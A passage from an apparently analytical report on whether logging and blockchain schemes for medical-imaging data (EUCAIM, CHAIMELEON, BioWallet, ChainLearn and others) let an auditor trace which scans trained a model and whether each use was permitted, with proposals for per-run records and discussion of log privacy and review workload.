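
The number of transactions per second matters only if designers choose to record a great deal. Suppose the nodule team trains on 10,000 CTs of 300 files each, and the program reads every file 50 times. Recording each read would require 150 million entries, which would take at least six months at the four to nine transactions a second that Samaniego and colleagues measured. If each hospital instead saved a list of the scans it used and put a hash of the list on the ledger, the training run would need three entries, which even the slowest network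 in these tests could handle.

Transaction cost is an even weaker guide. A cheap log can be incomplete, and an expensive one can be wrong.

Testers could check whether a log makes users accountable by seeding a realistic set of records with 20 improper uses, which might include a borrowed account, an expired project and a deleted entry. They would then measure how many of these uses reviewers found, how many innocent people the reviewers accused and how long they took to halt access. BioWallet's developers came closer to this than most when they tried five unauthorised requests, but they tested whether the system would refuse access, not whether a reviewer would notice misuse by someone who already had it.

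### Tracing in EUCAIM and CHAIMELEON

Cancer Image Europe is a more realistic case because researchers already use it, but the tracing on its private blockchain may not cover every hospital. EUCAIM's *Detailed Architecture* requires hospitals with their own nodes to connect to the shared login, catalogue and search services, but makes monitoring and traceability optional. If Hospital C leaves tracing out, the platform's record of the nodule project will have a gap there. The design is also meant to let hospitals see how researchers use their collections, but it does not define what a trace contains.

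The platform handles most of the information the auditor needs. To start federated training, a researcher chooses a program, sets its parameters, selects datasets she has permission to use and launches the job. The platform takes the models from Git, a system that keeps earlier versions of files. If the platform saved all these choices with the finished model, the auditor would have a good starting point.

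She would still need to know which individual scans were used. EUCAIM plans to let researchers narrow a dataset with filters, for example by type of scan or imaging protocol. The same filter will select different scans after a hospital adds or removes some, so a saved filter doesn't reliably record what the researchers used. The hospital has to save the list of scans the filter selected.

A service can check a researcher's login with the central identity service, or it can verify a digital signature without contacting any other system. EUCAIM recommends checking with the identity service, because someone may have revoked the researcher's credentials since she logged in. A hospital that checked only the signature could admit a researcher whose access had ended that morning, and its log would contain an apparently valid login.

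CHAIMELEON, a European cancer-imaging project, keeps its images and the computers that process them on one platform. This should make a complete record easier to produce, because a single operator can see both which files a program opens and what model it creates. EUCAIM, which considered CHAIMELEON's repository technology for its own shared storage, describes the storage and processing software but doesn't mention a tracing service, so its description doesn't show that CHAIMELEON keeps such a record.

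### One audit question for every scheme

The auditor's most basic question is which images trained version 3 and whether each use was permitted on the day it happened. In the table, "documented" means a law, guideline or published design specifies the record. "Claimed" means the developers promise the record without specifying it, and "absent" means the descriptions of the scheme do not mention it.

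| Scheme | Which images trained version 3? | Was each use permitted on that day? |
|---|---|---|
| European Health Data Space | Absent: the permit and logs cover data and users, with no required link to a model version | Documented: dated permit, named users and a reproducible list of opt-outs |
| Cancer Image Europe | Claimed: the platform traces data use, but its design does not define the trace | Documented for the project's approval, absent for each training run |
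| CHAIMELEON, as EUCAIM describes it | Absent | Absent |
| FLIP | Absent | Documented for each site's approval of the project |
| Patel | Absent | Documented: the patient's signed permission for each recipient |
| Samaniego and colleagues | Absent | Documented for the user's account, absent for the purpose |
| PQ-FundusChain | Absent | Documented: access policy for each photograph |
| VASCO | Absent | Documented: users whom the owner of each view has added or removed |
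| ChainLearn | Absent: hashes of the model and test data only | Absent |
| Jabarulla and Lee | Absent: approvals for each scan, but no record of training | Documented: the patient's approval and any withdrawal |
| BioWallet | Absent: each access, but no record of training | Documented: consent with a purpose and dates |
| SmartMed | Absent: each request, but no record of training | Documented for the decision, claimed for the purpose |
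| MedAccessX | Absent: each access, but no record of training | Documented for the decision, absent for the purpose |

No scheme records which images were used to train a model. Most were built to decide whether someone may open a file, and their records stop once that person has it. BioWallet records access to images but not the models that researchers make from them. ChainLearn does record the model, but not the images used to train it.

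Esperança and colleagues mention an older system, TrialChain, that comes somewhat closer. They say it traces every image that someone opens or annotates in a clinical trial, using hashes on a blockchain. This would help show which images were available for training, but the auditor would still have to connect them to version 3.

### A record for each training run

The hospitals could fill this gap with fairly simple software. Before each training run, Hospital A's computer would save a list of the scans it was about to use, with a hash of each one and the permission it had checked. It would add the time, the version of the training program and the model the run started from. After training, it would send a hash of the list and a hash of its updated model to a log that all three hospitals could read. The list itself would stay at Hospital A. In 2032 the auditor could ask for the list, compute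 its hash and compare it with the one in the shared log.

The starting model matters because old scans can still affect a new version. Suppose the hospitals removed 50 patients' scans after training version 2, then trained version 3 from version 2's parameters. Version 3's list would omit those 50 patients, although their scans had helped shape the model. The auditor would have to trace the versions back to the first one.

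A computer that is faulty or rigged could still save one list of scans and train on another. The auditor could compare the list with the archive's record of which scans it supplied, or ask the hospital to repeat the training. Comparing the records is more practical. Repeating the training would be expensive, and the result might not match exactly because training often involves chance.

### Private information in the logs

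Access logs can expose the patients they are meant to protect. A patient's name in the log of a lung cancer project reveals her diagnosis. The risk is greater on a blockchain, where every participant can read unencrypted data, so De R. dos Santos and colleagues advise against storing sensitive data there without encryption. Yet MedAccessX notifies outside monitoring systems of each new file, including its type and owner. If the notification listed the type as "chemotherapy record" and the owner by a patient's name, it alone would breach the patient's privacy.

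Logs also contain information about staff. Lehväslaiho and colleagues accept records of logins and transfers, but call a requirement to record everything users do in a secure environment "highly contentious". They consider it a severe violation of researchers' privacy and know of very few services that do it. They also doubt its value, because it produces huge amounts of data that are hard to analyse, and a program with a graphical interface can change data in memory without leaving a useful trace. They would rather keep copies of everything researchers export, so that someone can examine a suspicious file later.

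This is a good argument against recording every click, but a much weaker one against recording which scans a training program read. Such a record reveals little about the researcher, and reading scans is central to what she has permission to do. The two lead writers work for CSC, a Finnish computing centre that runs secure services for sensitive data, so they know the burden of logging well but also have an interest in limiting it. Copies of exports would have helped UK Biobank's investigators, who had to work from sellers' samples. But if a patient's data slipped into an export by mistake, it would stay in the copy for years, and the operator would have another archive to protect.

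The regulation requires logs of "activities" but does not specify how detailed they must be. The European Commission could do so in its forthcoming binding requirements for secure environments.

### Who reads the logs and who can stop the use

A log does little good if nobody reads it, and reading takes time. Suppose a hospital's staff open 50,000 records a day, five of them out of curiosity. Monitoring software flags 80% of the improper cases and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. These figures are invented, but they illustrate a general problem:

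| | Simple monitoring | Monitoring that knows who is treating whom |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent cases wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Flags per day | 254 | 29 |
| Real cases among them | 4 | 4 |
| Staff time at five minutes per flag | 21 hours | 2.4 hours |

With simple monitoring, reviewers would spend 21 hours a day to find four cases, and would probably start to dismiss flags without checking them. Linking the log to information about current treatment would save far more work than a faster ledger would. It would also create another store of sensitive information, although hospitals already hold most of it.

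Research logs should be easier to review because a project has few users and a narrow purpose. The nodule team has no reason to open knee scans, and a reviewer needs no medical training to notice if it does. It would be much harder to recognise that the team is using chest CTs to develop an unapproved product, because the permit would cover both the scans and the users.

Someone also has to be responsible for checking the logs. Lehväslaiho and colleagues propose that the operator of a secure environment do the routine monitoring and pass serious findings to the access body, which would investigate. They want the Commission to write this division into its binding rules so that access bodies and operators do not have to negotiate their own. Without a clear division, each could assume that the other was checking the logs. For hospitals, the Information Commissioner's warning on this matter addressed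 senior leaders personally.

The people who read the log should have the power to intervene or work closely with someone who does. Under the proposed guidance, operators must be able to halt access promptly when they find misuse. They should also give the access body an early warning within 24 hours, a detailed report within 72 hours and a final report within a month. In a federation, each hospital can halt access only to its own scans. A smart contract can block further requests from a suspended user, but only after somebody has decided to suspend that user.

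Halting access may come too late for a finished model. If the auditor finds in 2032 that version 3 was trained on scans without permission, clinics may already have relied on it for two years. The hospitals that supplied the scans can refuse to take part in version 4, but they cannot withdraw version 3 from other hospitals unless their agreement with the team gives them that right.
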